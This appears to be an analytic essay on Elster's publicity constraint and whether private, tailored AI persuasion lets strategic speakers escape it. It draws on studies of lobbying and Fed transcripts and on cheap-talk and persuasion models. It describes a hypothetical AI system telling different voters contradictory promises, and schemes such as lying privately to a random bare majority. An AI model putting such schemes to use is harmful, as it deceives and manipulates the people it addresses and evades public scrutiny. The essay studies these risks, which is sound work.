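# Personalized AI persuasion and the discipline of a public audience

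## How a public audience constrains speakers who argue for their own ends

People who argue in public for something they want usually have to explain why others should want it too. Political theorists attribute this to a shared audience that remembers what the speaker said and can compare it with what the speaker says next. The resulting limits make up the *publicity constraint*. In the newer practice of personalized AI persuasion, a conversational AI system argues with people privately, one at a time, and tailors its messages to each of them. The worry is that listeners who never learn what the others heard cannot compare messages, which may leave the speaker little reason to be consistent.

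Suppose a senator's largest donor owns steel mills and wants a tariff on foreign steel, and the senator supports it only because she wants the donor's money. She has to defend it at a town meeting attended by mill workers, a farmer who sells grain abroad and expects other countries to retaliate, a manufacturer who makes truck parts from imported steel, and a local reporter. She cannot tell them about the donor, so she says that a country needs to make its own steel in case of war, which is a reason anyone in the room could accept.

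Her national security argument for the steel tariff persuades people, but it then limits what she can ask for. The parts manufacturer asks whether steel from allied countries will be exempt, since nobody expects to fight them. Her argument implies that it should be, but the donor's toughest competitor is Canadian. A year later, the donor buys a garden furniture firm and wants a tariff on garden furniture too. The reporter still has notes of her original argument and can point out that it doesn't apply.

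The senator is a *strategic arguer*, meaning that she gives reasons because they serve her ends, whether or not she believes them. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, wrote about speakers like her from the mid-1980s on, often with examples from the assemblies that drafted constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 to 1791. He claimed that an audience makes even selfish speakers use impartial reasons, and that these reasons then limit what the speakers can demand. He called this effect the "civilizing force of hypocrisy".

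### Arguing and bargaining

Elster, in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French version of a 1995 essay, starts from two ways people reach agreement. They can argue, trying to persuade each other with reasons, or they can bargain, trading threats and promises. A reason has to be valid, but a threat only has to be credible, meaning that the other side must believe the speaker will carry it out. When the senator tells a colleague that she will vote for his dam if he votes for her tariff, she is bargaining and makes no appeal to national defence. Most real negotiations mix the two. Unions and employers threaten each other, but they also argue about the expected rate of inflation, which Elster observes they can no more bargain over than tomorrow's weather.

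The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished people who seek a shared understanding with their listeners from people who act strategically, to get their way. Anyone who seeks understanding makes three commitments in speaking: that the statement is true, that the norms behind it are right, and that the speaker is sincere. Elster is interested in speakers who only want to win but would like to pass for people seeking understanding. Their strategic arguments depend on sincere argument, because they have to imitate it by appearing to honour the same commitments.

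Elster gives five reasons why a selfish speaker would offer impartial arguments. The plainest is that some listeners have no stake in the outcome. The mill workers will back the tariff and the farmer will oppose it whatever is said, but a retired teacher could go either way, and an impartial reason may move her. Second, there is a social norm against naked appeals to interest, and people who break it suffer for it. Third, a speaker who seems to stand on principle looks unwilling to compromise, so opponents may give way sooner, which suits speakers who have little else to bargain with. Fourth, public-spirited language can hide a private deal by making a law's real effects harder for the losers to discover, an argument Elster takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Macey. Fifth, a winner who offers a fair-sounding reason spares the losing side some humiliation.

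### From a selfish aim to an impartial reason

The mechanism begins with a refusal by the listeners. Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior*, a book from 2007, points out that a speaker who asked for a policy because it was good for her would persuade nobody, and that informal sanctions would make her less effective afterwards. So she picks a reason that does not depend on who she is. (Immanuel Kant had already asked whether the principle behind a policy could withstand publicity, but as a test of justice; Elster describes what actual listeners do to actual speakers.)

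Having to argue impartially would not by itself constrain speakers much, because they can choose among many impartial arguments. Elster notes that one can argue impartially from need, merit, contribution, rights or total welfare, or even for drawing lots. At Philadelphia, delegates who wanted Senate seats to follow population demanded equal treatment of individuals, while their opponents demanded equal treatment of states. Elster writes that a person would have to be "unlucky or incompetent" not to find some conception of fairness that matched her interest. Speakers can also choose among theories of cause and effect. Someone who wants lower taxes on the rich, for example, can argue that the benefits trickle down to the poor.

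The mechanism works because speakers face two further constraints, which Elster's article *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997) calls the imperfection constraint and the consistency constraint.

The *imperfection constraint* is that listeners see through a reason that fits the speaker's interest too neatly. Elster imagines rich people who ask for a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else, on the ground that everyone will benefit in the end. The argument is impartial, but it will make people suspicious. The rich would do better to propose a cut for some of the wealthy and some of the less well off. A cut for the poor alone would also have good chances, but the rich would get nothing out of it. A selfish speaker therefore does best with an argument that differs enough from her interest to be believable but still gets her something she wants. Because the argument supports only the policy it fits,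 she has to ask for that policy instead of the one she wanted, and so hypocrisy begins to change what people do as well as what they say.

The effect in Elster's historical cases is weaker than the word "civilizing" suggests. Speakers who disguised their aims had to make some concessions at the margin, but their intended victims mostly still lost. In the 1920s, Yale wanted fewer Jewish students but, after a scandal at Harvard, did not want to announce a quota. Its officials instead adopted a goal of geographical diversity so that they could admit fewer applicants from New York, which had a large Jewish population. But the rule could also help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee or hurt an atheist from New York. In debates over voting rights, limiting the vote to property owners too obviously favored the rich, so literacy was a more presentable criterion because it correlated only roughly with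 property. People who wanted to keep black citizens or Catholics out of politics also used the literacy criterion.

Elster's general claim is only that strategic argument tends to give fairer results than bargaining, because the powerful cannot use their full power. He warned that these remarks were speculative. The examples show that the pattern occurs, but not how often. In a footnote to the 1997 article, he sketched an experiment that would provide more evidence. People would choose among several rules of fairness, and the experiment would test whether they pick the one that serves them perfectly or one that serves them moderately.

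### Staying with the reason

The *consistency constraint* works over time. A speaker who has used a principle in public and drops it when it stops being useful "will be seen as opportunistic", as Elster put it in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Publicity* (2005) quotes this wording. Elster gives an example about charity. A man who would rather keep his money sees that other people give little, and decides that in fairness he need not give more than they do. (Had they given a lot, he would have decided that his own gift could do little good.) Then the others become generous. By his own principle he should now give more, and he cannot switch to the other argument without noticing what he is doing.

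In that example, the man keeps to the rule to protect his self-esteem, even if nobody else is watching. Elster's definition of the constraint includes the disadvantage of looking inconsistent, whether to others or to oneself.

Listeners who punish inconsistency need a way to tell a hypocrite from a person who has changed her mind. *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, Damele's study of how Italy wrote its postwar constitution, reports two signs that Elster suggested. An honest convert openly disowns the earlier view and tries to remedy the decisions it led to, or else accepts an argument against her own interest. Neither sign is infallible. The law professor Louis Michael Seidman went further in *Comments on Elster* (1997), observing that selfish and principled motives will often look identical from outside once speakers respect both constraints. This is only a limited problem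 for Elster's theory, because he expects the selfish speaker to end up behaving much as a principled one would.

A public audience constrains honest people too. James Madison explained long afterwards that the Philadelphia delegates met in secret because anyone who had taken a public position would have felt obliged to keep it, even after hearing a better argument. Damele gives the example of Amintore Fanfani, an Italian Christian Democrat who had signed a motion to keep political programmes out of the constitution. In a closed commission, Fanfani moved some way towards the communist leader Palmiro Togliatti, who wanted a programme in it, and a compromise followed. Damele thinks Fanfani could hardly have done this in public. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* argues that people who are not allowed to mention their interests cannot understand their conflicts well enough to settle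 them fairly. Some field studies, however, suggest that speakers appeal to self-interest more in front of an audience.

Elster limited the consistency constraint, writing that consistency is necessary for duping people but not for persuading them. A listener with no stake may know that the senator works for her donor and still find the argument about war convincing. A speaker has to worry about her record only if she needs people to think she is sincere.

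### Coming to believe it, and being copied

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Elster finds in Habermas's view of politics the assumption that people cannot keep pretending to care about the common good without eventually coming to care about it. They are like the unbeliever in Pascal's wager, who acquires faith by going through its motions. The usual explanation would be dissonance reduction, in which people adjust a belief to relieve the discomfort of saying one thing and believing another.

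The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Elster with that explanation, but he warns in his 1986 essay that it is "a dangerous argument". A preference that someone adopts to escape discomfort is not autonomous, and the case for public debate was supposed to rest on people changing their minds for good reasons. He prefers to appeal to the power of reason, arguing that someone who speaks with the voice of reason is also exposed to it. Robert Goodin, whose account the encyclopedia presents alongside Elster's, thinks that stating a public reason reminds people of principles they already held but had not connected with the issue.

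Speakers may also come to believe their public arguments without becoming any less self-interested. Elster cites a suggestion by the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues that wage negotiators choose convenient comparisons for tactical reasons and may then forget that they did so. In 1986 he had already noted that almost any arrangement that serves the common good also gives some group an extra benefit, and that the group can sincerely adopt whichever economic theory makes its preferred arrangement look like the only option. His example was the economics of the early Reagan administration. A senator who has convinced herself that a steel tariff serves the public is no longer a hypocrite, but she still supports the same tariff. The claim that public argument civilizes speakers is the shakiest part of the theory, but the two constraints do not depend on it.

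Elster's multiplier claim is shaky for another reason: he had no proof of it. He suggested that a few impartial people might lead many selfish ones to imitate them. All five of his motives for arguing assume that some people really are impartial, since there is no point in imitating a type that everyone knows doesn't exist. Imitators also benefit because nobody can be certain who is truly impartial. Elster modeled his suggestion on a result that the economist David Kreps and colleagues proved in 1982 for a repeated game, in which a few players willing to cooperate can give the rest a selfish reason to act as if they were willing too. In a footnote, he called his own version purely speculative and said he did not know whether a similar proof would work for impartiality, though he added that a small multiplier needs no proof.

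### What the listeners have to do

A public audience can constrain a speaker only if its members hear the same words, or can find out what the others heard, which makes them a *common audience*. They must also remember what she said and compare her statements. And they must be able to punish her when the statements don't match, by voting against her, shaming her, or not believing her next time.

The filter on selfish reasons hardly depends on a crowd, since the donor's wishes would persuade the farmer in his own kitchen no more than they would persuade the town meeting. The imperfection constraint requires somebody who knows what the speaker stands to gain, and in a hall one such person can tell the rest. Consistency depends most on a common audience, because someone has to hear both statements to notice that they conflict.

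Speakers can escape some of the constraints of a common audience by being vague or by meeting in private. When Italy's constitution-makers fought over whether to declare marriage indissoluble, Togliatti and the Christian Democrat Aldo Moro agreed to call the family a "natural society", a phrase that, as Damele explains, allowed several readings. At Philadelphia, where the convention met in private, the southern delegates hardly tried to argue that slavery was right. They threatened to leave the union, and Elster suspects that in public they would have had to put things more delicately.

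Still, a speaker who uses a vague phrase gives everyone the same phrase, and the delegates behind a closed door hear one another. But a speaker who persuades people one by one can argue in clear terms and give every listener a different message.

### The escape argument

Stated in these terms, the worry about AI becomes an argument with four premises. Call it the *escape argument*.

1. The discipline that publicity imposes depends on a common audience.
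2. AI systems let a speaker address each person privately, persuasively and at scale.
3. What one person hears rarely reaches another.
4. The speaker gains by telling different people different things.

Therefore the publicity constraint lapses for a strategic arguer who uses such a system.

Elster's work bears mainly on premise 1 and supports it only in part. Even a lone listener rejects openly selfish reasons. Speakers also still avoid inconsistency to protect their own self-esteem, although this may do little to restrain a senator who leaves the talking to software, since she need never say the reasons aloud or even read them. Only the outside check on consistency clearly depends on a common audience.

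The other premises are factual claims, and each could be false. Premise 2 matters only if private conversations persuade people at least about as well as the public speech they replace. Premise 3 is harder to satisfy at the scale described in premise 2. If each of ten thousand recipients independently had a one in a thousand chance of showing the message to a reporter, the chance that none of them did would be below one in ten thousand. The reporter would still have to notice that two of the messages conflict. Premise 4 fails wherever a single good reason persuades everybody. Elster's remark about persuasion also applies here. If listeners judge the argument and ignore the speaker's record, the consistency constraint was already weak, and speakers gain less by escaping it.

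The escape argument also combines two practices that a speaker can use independently. *Separation* means addressing listeners privately, so that they don't see each other's messages. *Tailoring* means changing the message to suit each listener. A bank that mails every customer the same letter separates without tailoring. A candidate who makes one pitch to farmers and another to nurses in the same televised speech tailors without separating. Neither practice alone lets a speaker escape the constraint of a public audience, because customers who compared the bank's letters would find no differences, and the farmers and nurses hear both of the candidate's pitches.

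The constraint also depends on what the speaker tailors. Suppose the senator has an AI system argue for her tariff with every voter in the state. The system might change only its style, using short words for one voter, statistics for another and Spanish for a third. Anyone who compared those conversations would find nothing to object to. But it might instead change its claims and promises, telling the parts manufacturer that the duty will end in two years and the mill workers that it is permanent. Those statements can't both be true, and anyone who compared them would see that she had misled at least one of the two.

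Tailoring reasons is harder to judge. The system could talk about jobs to the mill workers, about war to a retired officer, and about coal-burning foreign mills to a voter worried about the climate. All three reasons might be sound, and politicians have long offered several reasons for one policy. But the reasons can commit the senator to different policies. The argument from war implies an exemption for allies, which the argument from jobs does not. In the town hall, the parts manufacturer heard the argument from war and could ask about Canadian steel. If the system talks to him only about jobs, he has no reason to ask, and the senator can keep the duty on Canadian steel without telling anyone anything false.

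## Evidence on whether publicity improves what speakers say

Speakers would gain little by escaping a public audience if it never disciplined anyone. Elster's historical cases can't settle whether an audience disciplines speakers, but a handful of later studies compared how people argue with and without one, and the results of several count against his view.

The strong claim in his theory is that publicity improves speakers: they give less selfish reasons, and eventually they may have less selfish motives. The weaker claim is that publicity exposes contradictions, so a speaker who contradicts herself suffers for it. The escape argument depends only on the weaker claim. Even if publicity leaves a senator as greedy as before, she can lose votes when a reporter catches her in a contradiction, which gives her a reason to prefer private conversations.

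The claim about motives is also very hard to test, because outsiders cannot know a speaker's real motives with any certainty. Eriksen (2009), in *Explicating social action*, objects that Elster attributes literacy tests for voting to prejudice or group interest, although many people who argued for the tests may have believed what they said. Contradictions are easier to find, since outsiders only have to compare two statements.

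### Lobbyists who sound more selfish in public

The most direct test of the strong claim is the Swedish political scientist Daniel Naurin's study of business lobbyists, described in *Taking Transparency Seriously*. He needed examples of the same kind of argument made with and without publicity. In Sweden, almost any letter to a ministry becomes public at once, whereas the European Commission used to keep lobbyists' letters confidential. When the European Union adopted a freedom of information rule in 2001, the Commission applied it to old correspondence too, and Naurin obtained about seventy letters whose writers had not expected outsiders to read them.

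He compared these with letters to Swedish ministries from the same industries, including chemicals and transport. All of them concerned environmental policy, where it is fairly easy to tell a company's profits from the common good. He also interviewed 18 lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm. Each advised the same invented client, a road transport organisation threatened by an environmental proposal, on how to argue.

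Elster's theory predicts that the Swedish lobbyists would argue less selfishly in public than in private. *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?* (Naurin, 2006) reports that they instead stressed their own group's interests more in public. In private, successful lobbyists relied on arguments and made little use of threats or deals. Naurin's book *Deliberation behind closed doors* concludes that business lobbyists have to adapt to the norms of public debate even in private. This fits the point that selfish reasons also fail with a single listener.

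Naurin's explanation is that Elster imagined the wrong audience. Elster assumed listeners are citizens who want to hear about the common good, but a trade association also has members who want to see it fight for them. A selfish argument in a public letter may be meant for those members, even if it does nothing to persuade the ministry.

Naurin judges how public a speech is by the variety of its listeners. A speech to a thousand like-minded members is less public than one to fifty people who include opponents and independent experts. By that standard, a letter that anyone may request but only the member firms read is hardly public. His result therefore counts more against hopes for transparency laws than against Elster's account of a mixed audience like the senator's town meeting. Naurin also warns that lobbyists may not be typical, and that the officials they write to are not making the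 final decision in front of them. Brussels and Stockholm may differ in other ways that affect how people write to officials.

The sociologist Nina Eliasoph found a similar pattern when she spent time with American activist groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the activists talked about justice and the common good in backroom conversations but used more self-regarding arguments in front of an audience. They had no profits to protect, so pressure from paying members is an unlikely explanation. They may have thought that strangers would trust someone with a personal stake more than someone with a cause. If so, having an audience still filtered what they said, but by discouraging impartial reasons.

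In a 1997 study that the encyclopedia also describes, Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer examined the European Union's "comitology" committees, in which national representatives oversee how the Commission carries out EU law. Most people don't know these committees exist, yet Joerges and Neyer found public-spirited argument in them, so such argument evidently doesn't require a crowd. But committee members hear one another, which makes them a common audience even when the public is absent. A speaker who approached each member alone would be in a different situation, which the study did not cover.

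Together, these findings make it hard to maintain that publicity generally makes speakers less selfish. They bear much less on the weaker claim that publicity makes speakers more consistent, because they concern the kinds of reasons people gave. A lobbyist could argue for his industry in every letter without contradicting himself.

### What publicity costs

Critics of publicity often complain that it makes people too consistent. Madison worried that delegates would be bound by their public positions, but his worry is also testimony that publicity does keep speakers consistent. Naurin adds that audiences treat hesitation as weakness, so politicians can't think aloud in front of them. In 2001, 49 Swedish municipalities routinely held committee meetings in public. Some municipalities later closed their meetings again, reportedly because discussion had become too stiff.

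The best data on this drawback come from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Nineteen officials discuss interest rates at its Federal Open Market Committee, and 12 of them vote at any given meeting. In 1993 the committee decided to begin releasing full transcripts. Alan Greenspan, its chairman, had warned Congress that members would stop airing half-formed ideas if they expected them to be published. Transcripts also survived from earlier meetings, when members had not expected publication.

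*Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) compares meetings of the Federal Reserve's policy committee before and after its 1993 decision to publish transcripts. The data, which Meade and Stasavage describe on the economics site VoxEU, cover 1989 to 1997 and record what each official, voting or not, said about the proposed policy. Greenspan, the chairman, usually proposed an interest rate and then asked for the others' views. After the 1993 decision, officials were less willing to voice disagreement with the proposed rate or with the committee's signal of where rates might go next. Meade and Stasavage attribute this to career concerns. An expert who wants to look competent on the record may not want to contradict a respected colleague who has already spoken.

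Officials had long disagreed more often in discussion than in their votes. Meade (2005) found that members formally dissented in 7.5 percent of votes, while the rate of disagreement in discussions of the short-term interest rate was around 30 percent. Publicity is one possible reason, but the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's united front to the power of the chair, whose preferences the final decision has tracked very closely. The chair's power could explain why formal dissent was rare all along, but it would explain a fall after 1993 only if Greenspan's power over the committee grew at about the same time.

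From 1957 to 2013, the presidents of the regional reserve banks dissented 241 times and the Fed's governors, who are based in Washington, dissented 208 times, according to figures in Calomiris (2020). But from 1994 to 2013, the governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissents. The transcripts exposed both groups equally, so publication alone can't explain why only the governors almost stopped dissenting. Calomiris thinks members settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. Governors have more chances to do that because they work alongside the chairman.

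Opening a meeting to the public may push the real decisions into lunches and corridors, a problem Naurin calls leakage. The Bank of England tries to limit it by keeping some of the discussion private from the start. According to the journalist Kathleen Hays, the Bank followed advice to publish transcripts of only the second day of its policy meetings, and only years later.

Fed officials changed what they said because people would read it years later, which is good evidence that a future audience can constrain a speaker. But they voiced less disagreement as a result, so the change is poor evidence that the audience improves the discussion.

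Publicity can also make speakers' reasons worse. In a 2004 argument summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Simone Chambers accepts that public speakers have to defend their claims and appeal to widely shared interests. But she argues that they also have an incentive to please the crowd, with reasons that may be shallow or manipulative. For example, a narrow but well-informed private argument about one town's steel mill might be replaced in public by a slogan about national greatness. Elster himself wrote that an audience tends to replace the language of interest with the language of reason, but also to replace impartial motives with "passionate ones". These may be less selfish than calculating motives without being any fairer.

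### How audiences treat people who contradict themselves

The weaker claim requires listeners to mind when a speaker's statements don't match, and psychologists have some evidence that they do. In 2017 Jillian Jordan and colleagues proposed that people dislike hypocrites because condemning bad behaviour falsely implies that they don't engage in it themselves. In their experiments, participants were more convinced of a speaker's good conduct when he condemned bad behaviour than when he directly claimed to behave well. They also judged hypocrites more harshly than people who had lied outright about their conduct, but did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted doing what they condemned.

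That last result fits Elster's view that consistency matters only to speakers who want to seem sincere. The participants objected to a false impression, and an admission removes it. Extending the result to the escape argument seems reasonable where each listener takes the senator's message as a sign of what she will do, but the experiments concerned a mismatch between words and deeds, not between two sets of words.

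Game theory helps explain why anyone would bother to punish hypocrites. Suppose that some senators who cite national security mean it and others are working for a donor. If insincere senators risk nothing by citing it, both kinds will, and voters learn nothing from hearing it. Now suppose that voters punish a senator when they discover that she didn't mean it. Let the voters' trust be worth 1 to her, let *L* be her loss if she is exposed, and let *q* be the chance of exposure. An insincere senator gains by pretending only if *q* × *L* is less than 1. A sincere senator has nothing to expose, so she can keep citing national security. When *q* × *L* is greater than 1, only sincere senators cite it, and voters can believe them.

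Even people who don't object to smoking have a reason to scorn a health minister who campaigns against it and smokes in secret, because punishing such pretense helps keep everyone's public statements informative. But the punishment depends on detection. If the penalty for exposure is five times as large as the benefit of being trusted, a speaker loses on average by pretending once the chance of exposure rises above one in five. A speaker who can reduce that chance to one in fifty, perhaps by talking to voters separately, can gain by pretending again unless the penalty becomes ten times as large.

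Political scientists have tried to measure the penalty politicians face for inconsistency. In a survey experiment published in 2007, Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge how a president handled a foreign invasion. They disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene and then stayed out than of one who stayed out from the beginning. The outcome abroad was the same, so the difference had to come from the threat and the retreat. In 2016, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed that some of the disapproval was for making the threat at all. Inconsistency still lowered approval, but by less than Tomz's comparison suggests.

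Evidence from actual negotiations supports the same conclusion. Sara Hagemann, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, studied lawmaking from 1999 to 2014 in the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate, and drew on 23 interviews with senior officials. Publishing legislative records discouraged marginal amendments and made governments' stated positions more credible, probably because a government finds it harder to abandon a position on the record. Publication did not cause gridlock or prolong negotiations, contrary to what Madison's worry would suggest.

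The consistency constraint therefore has better support than the rest of Elster's theory. Naurin's letters and Eliasoph's activists are evidence against the idea that an audience reliably drives out selfish reasons, and the imperfection constraint rests mainly on historical examples. There is decent evidence that people feel bound by what they have said on the record and that others hold it against them when they abandon it. But Tomz's respondents read about both the threat and the retreat. A voter who talks privately with the senator's AI system hears only one of any two contradictory statements and has to learn about the other from somebody else.

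## Models of speaking to audiences together and separately

Even a voter who hears only her own conversation with the senator's AI system can decide how much of it to believe. If she knows that the senator would make the same promise whether or not it was true, she has good reason to ignore it. Game theorists have studied when a listener in her position should believe a speaker. Their results complicate the escape argument, because listeners may all stop believing a speaker who gives up public talk for private talk.

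Most of the models concern *cheap talk*, meaning statements that take no money or effort to make, bind no one and can't be verified. They usually also leave out reputation, so lying has no later consequences for the speaker. Any honesty has to come from what she stands to gain when she speaks.

### One speaker, two listeners

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked whether a politician should meet liberal and conservative constituents separately or together. In their model, a speaker knows which of two situations is real, but the two listeners don't. Each listener then chooses between two actions and wants the one that suits the real situation. The speaker cares about both choices.

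Suppose the senator knows whether her steel tariff will end after two years or be permanent. The parts manufacturer should keep his plant open if the tariff is temporary and move it abroad if it is permanent. A mill worker should stay in her job if the tariff is permanent and train for another trade if it is temporary. The senator wants both to stay where they are in either case.

In the model, the senator's payoff from a listener who picks the wrong action for the situation is 0. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be her payoffs when the manufacturer acts correctly on a temporary and a permanent tariff, respectively, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be her corresponding payoffs when the worker acts correctly. Suppose *v*₁ = 3, *v*₂ = −1, *w*₁ = −1 and *w*₂ = 3. The senator gains 3 if the manufacturer learns that the tariff is temporary, because he stays, and loses 1 if he learns that it is permanent, because he leaves.

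When the senator is alone with the manufacturer and the tariff is temporary, she tells him the truth, because that gives her 3 and a lie gives her 0. If the tariff is permanent, the truth gives her −1 and a lie still gives her 0, so she again says it is temporary. He hears the same thing either way, so he learns nothing from it. Honest talk with him is possible only if *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both zero or more. Likewise, honest talk with the worker is possible only if *w*₁ and *w*₂ are both zero or more, and in this example the senator would always tell the worker that the tariff is permanent.

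When both listeners are in one room, the senator can make only one statement. If the tariff is temporary, telling the truth earns her 3 from the manufacturer and −1 from the worker. If it is permanent, these payoffs are reversed. Her total is 2 either way, while a lie that both believe earns 0, so she tells the truth and both listeners can believe her. Honest public talk is possible whenever *v*₁ + *w*₁ and *v*₂ + *w*₂ are both zero or more.

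Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*, meaning that the speaker is credible with both listeners together but with neither alone. Nobody has to catch her in a contradiction or remember what she said last year. Elster's consistency constraint relies on a later penalty, whereas the senator in this example is honest because any lie that pleases one listener drives the other away.

A second listener doesn't always make a speaker more honest. In two cases, the speaker would be honest with one listener alone but not with the other. In *one-sided discipline*, her interest in the first listener is strong enough to keep her honest in public. In *subversion*, the presence of the other listener makes public honesty impossible. The payoffs below produce these cases and the two simpler ones.

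| Case | *v*₁, *v*₂ (manufacturer) | *w*₁, *w*₂ (worker) | Sums | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | neither | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | manufacturer only | yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 | manufacturer only | no |
| Full communication | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | both | yes |
| No communication | 1, −3 | −3, 1 | −2, −2 | neither | no |

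Letters of recommendation are an everyday example of subversion, since a referee may be less frank if the candidate will read the letter. Summit meetings are another, since heads of state who negotiated entirely in public might posture for voters at home and say nothing of substance to each other. The last row of the table matters for the senator because it has the same pattern of signs as mutual discipline. She still wants the manufacturer to think the tariff is temporary and the worker to think it is permanent, but in this case the bad news harms her more than the good news helps her, so she would lie in public too.

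With only two possible situations, a speaker reveals either everything or nothing. In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) let the truth be any number between 0 and 1 and give each listener a bias, the gap between the choice he prefers and the one the speaker wants him to make. In their basic example, a public speaker behaves as if she faced one listener with the average of the two biases. If the biases are ½ and −½, she can tell neither listener anything credible in private but can tell both everything in public, because the average is zero. If the biases are 0 and ½, she can tell the first listener everything in private but can say nothing credible in public, because the average of ¼ is already too large.

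A speaker does best in public when her listeners disagree with her in opposite directions, and at least as well in private as in public when they are far from her on average. She can often convey more by combining the two, using a public statement to narrow the possibilities and private messages to fill in details. Goltsman and Pavlov describe publicity as a way for the speaker to commit to not telling each listener a different lie. On that view, the constraint of speaking publicly is useful to the speaker, and a strategic arguer might choose to keep it.

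### When private talk pays

If the senator speaks to each listener separately, she can tell the manufacturer that the tariff is temporary and the worker that it is permanent. If both believed her, she would earn 3 in either situation, rather than the 2 she earns by telling the truth in public. But neither has any reason to believe her. Farrell and Gibbons call private statements in the mutual discipline case "necessarily meaningless", because the listeners know her interests and can work out that she would say the same thing whatever the truth.

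The senator's result from meaningless talk depends on what her listeners would do anyway. If the manufacturer would move and the worker would retrain unless given a good reason not to, private talk doesn't change their plans, and the senator gets −1 instead of the 2 she would have got from public honesty. If both would stay by default, she gets 3 as long as they remain uninformed, and she does best to avoid the question. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Both may stay with the firm while neither knows who will get it, so the boss gains nothing by announcing the winner.

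They expect such a speaker to refuse to speak in public, though he might still talk in private. The senator could then use private conversations in place of a town meeting. She could answer every voter's question about the tariff without telling any of them anything they could rely on, and she would gain by avoiding a public statement.

The speaker can change minds with private cheap talk only under one of three conditions, all of which the two-listener model excludes. Her listeners may take what she says at face value. They may not know that her messages differ from listener to listener, and so give a private promise the trust that a public one would deserve. Or she may need to persuade only some of them. The first two conditions depend on listeners' mistakes, which experience or a newspaper story might correct. But a speaker who needs only part of her audience can gain from lying even to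 listeners who make no mistakes.

### Winning a bare majority

Salcedo's *Persuading part of an audience* (2019) shows how this could work in an election. A candidate knows whether she is good or bad for the voters, who all want the same thing. They initially believe she is good with probability *p*, and each votes for her only if that probability reaches one half. With *p* = 0.4 and 101 voters, she would lose if she said nothing.

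She can win with the following strategy. If she is good, she tells all 101 voters that she is good. If she is bad, she picks 51 of them at random, tells them that she is good, and tells the other 50 the truth. The voters know her strategy, but none of them knows whether he is among the 51.

In 1,000 such elections, the candidate is good in 400, and a given voter hears that she is good every time. She is bad in the other 600, but he still hears that she is good in about 303 of them, when he is among the 51 of 101 voters who get that message. He therefore hears the claim about 703 times, and it is true 400 times. When he hears it, he should believe it with probability 400/703, or about 0.57, which is above one half, so he votes for her. At least 51 voters always hear the claim, so she wins whether she is good or bad.

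If *g* is the share of the audience that the speaker has to persuade, the highest belief she can guarantee in that share is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*g*).

The same claim fails in public. If voters believed a public announcement, a bad candidate would make it as readily as a good one. The announcement would then carry no information, so belief would stay at 0.4 and the candidate would lose. The private claim is credible because bad candidates make it to fewer people, so a voter who hears it has some evidence that it is true.

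The advantage shrinks as the speaker needs more of her audience. If she needed 76 of the 101 votes, belief would rise only to about 0.47 and she would lose. If she needed all of them, it would stay at 0.4. The advantage grows quickly when she needs very few. Salcedo mentions a job seeker who can apply to many firms but needs only one offer. With 100 employers and a starting belief of 0.1 that the applicant is good, the formula gives a belief of about 0.92.

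To get that result, though, an unqualified applicant would have to make her claim to one randomly chosen employer and pass up the other 99. The candidate must also limit her lies. In the model she gains nothing from a 52nd vote, so when she is bad she lets 50 voters know it. If she also cared about the size of her majority, or feared that a few supporters would stay home, she would lie to more voters. If she lied to everyone, the claim would be worth no more in private than in public. The result therefore depends on the speaker knowing exactly how many people she needs to persuade and gaining nothing from persuading more.

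Salcedo's candidate succeeds without knowing anything about the individual voters. They all have the same tastes, and she chooses at random which ones to lie to. Premise 4 of the escape argument, that a speaker gains by telling different people different things, can therefore be true even when the listeners have no differences to tailor messages to. Her scheme works only if the 51 voters she lies to don't talk to the other 50, since any of the 50 could tell them the truth.

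### Announcing the rule in advance

In another family of models, the speaker announces and commits to a rule for what she will say in each situation before she learns the truth, and the listeners trust her to follow it. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, a framework that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The speaker can't lie about the rule, but she can design one that misleads people exactly as much as she needs.

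Commitment helps a public speaker a great deal. Suppose Salcedo's candidate promises to announce that she is good whenever that is true and two thirds of the time when it is false. If she is good in 400 of 1,000 elections, voters would hear the announcement in those 400 and in 400 of the other 600. On hearing it, they would think there is a one-half probability that she is good, which is just enough for them to elect her, so she would win 800 times. With private messages she wins all 1,000 without commitment.

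The gap can be much wider when voters want different things. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters and three equally likely situations, A, B and C. We can picture a candidate who will put a new factory in one of three towns. Each town has two voters, who gain ½ if their town gets the factory and lose 1, perhaps in taxes, if it goes elsewhere. The seventh voter gains ½ wherever it goes. The candidate knows the location and needs four votes.

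In private, she recommends herself to the three voters who will gain and to one of the other four, chosen at random. A voter in town A always receives the recommendation when the factory is coming to A, and a quarter of the time when the factory is going to B or C. If he receives it, there is a two-thirds chance that the factory is coming to his town. His expected gain (⅔ × ½) equals his expected loss (⅓ × 1), so he is willing to vote for her. She always gets four votes and wins, though each time one of the four voters votes against his own interest.

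She can never win with a public message. The seventh voter is already on her side, so she needs three of the other six, and they must come from at least two towns. But voters in a town support her only if they think it has at least a two-thirds chance of getting the factory. Everyone has heard the same message and holds the same beliefs, and two towns can't both have a two-thirds chance of getting one factory.

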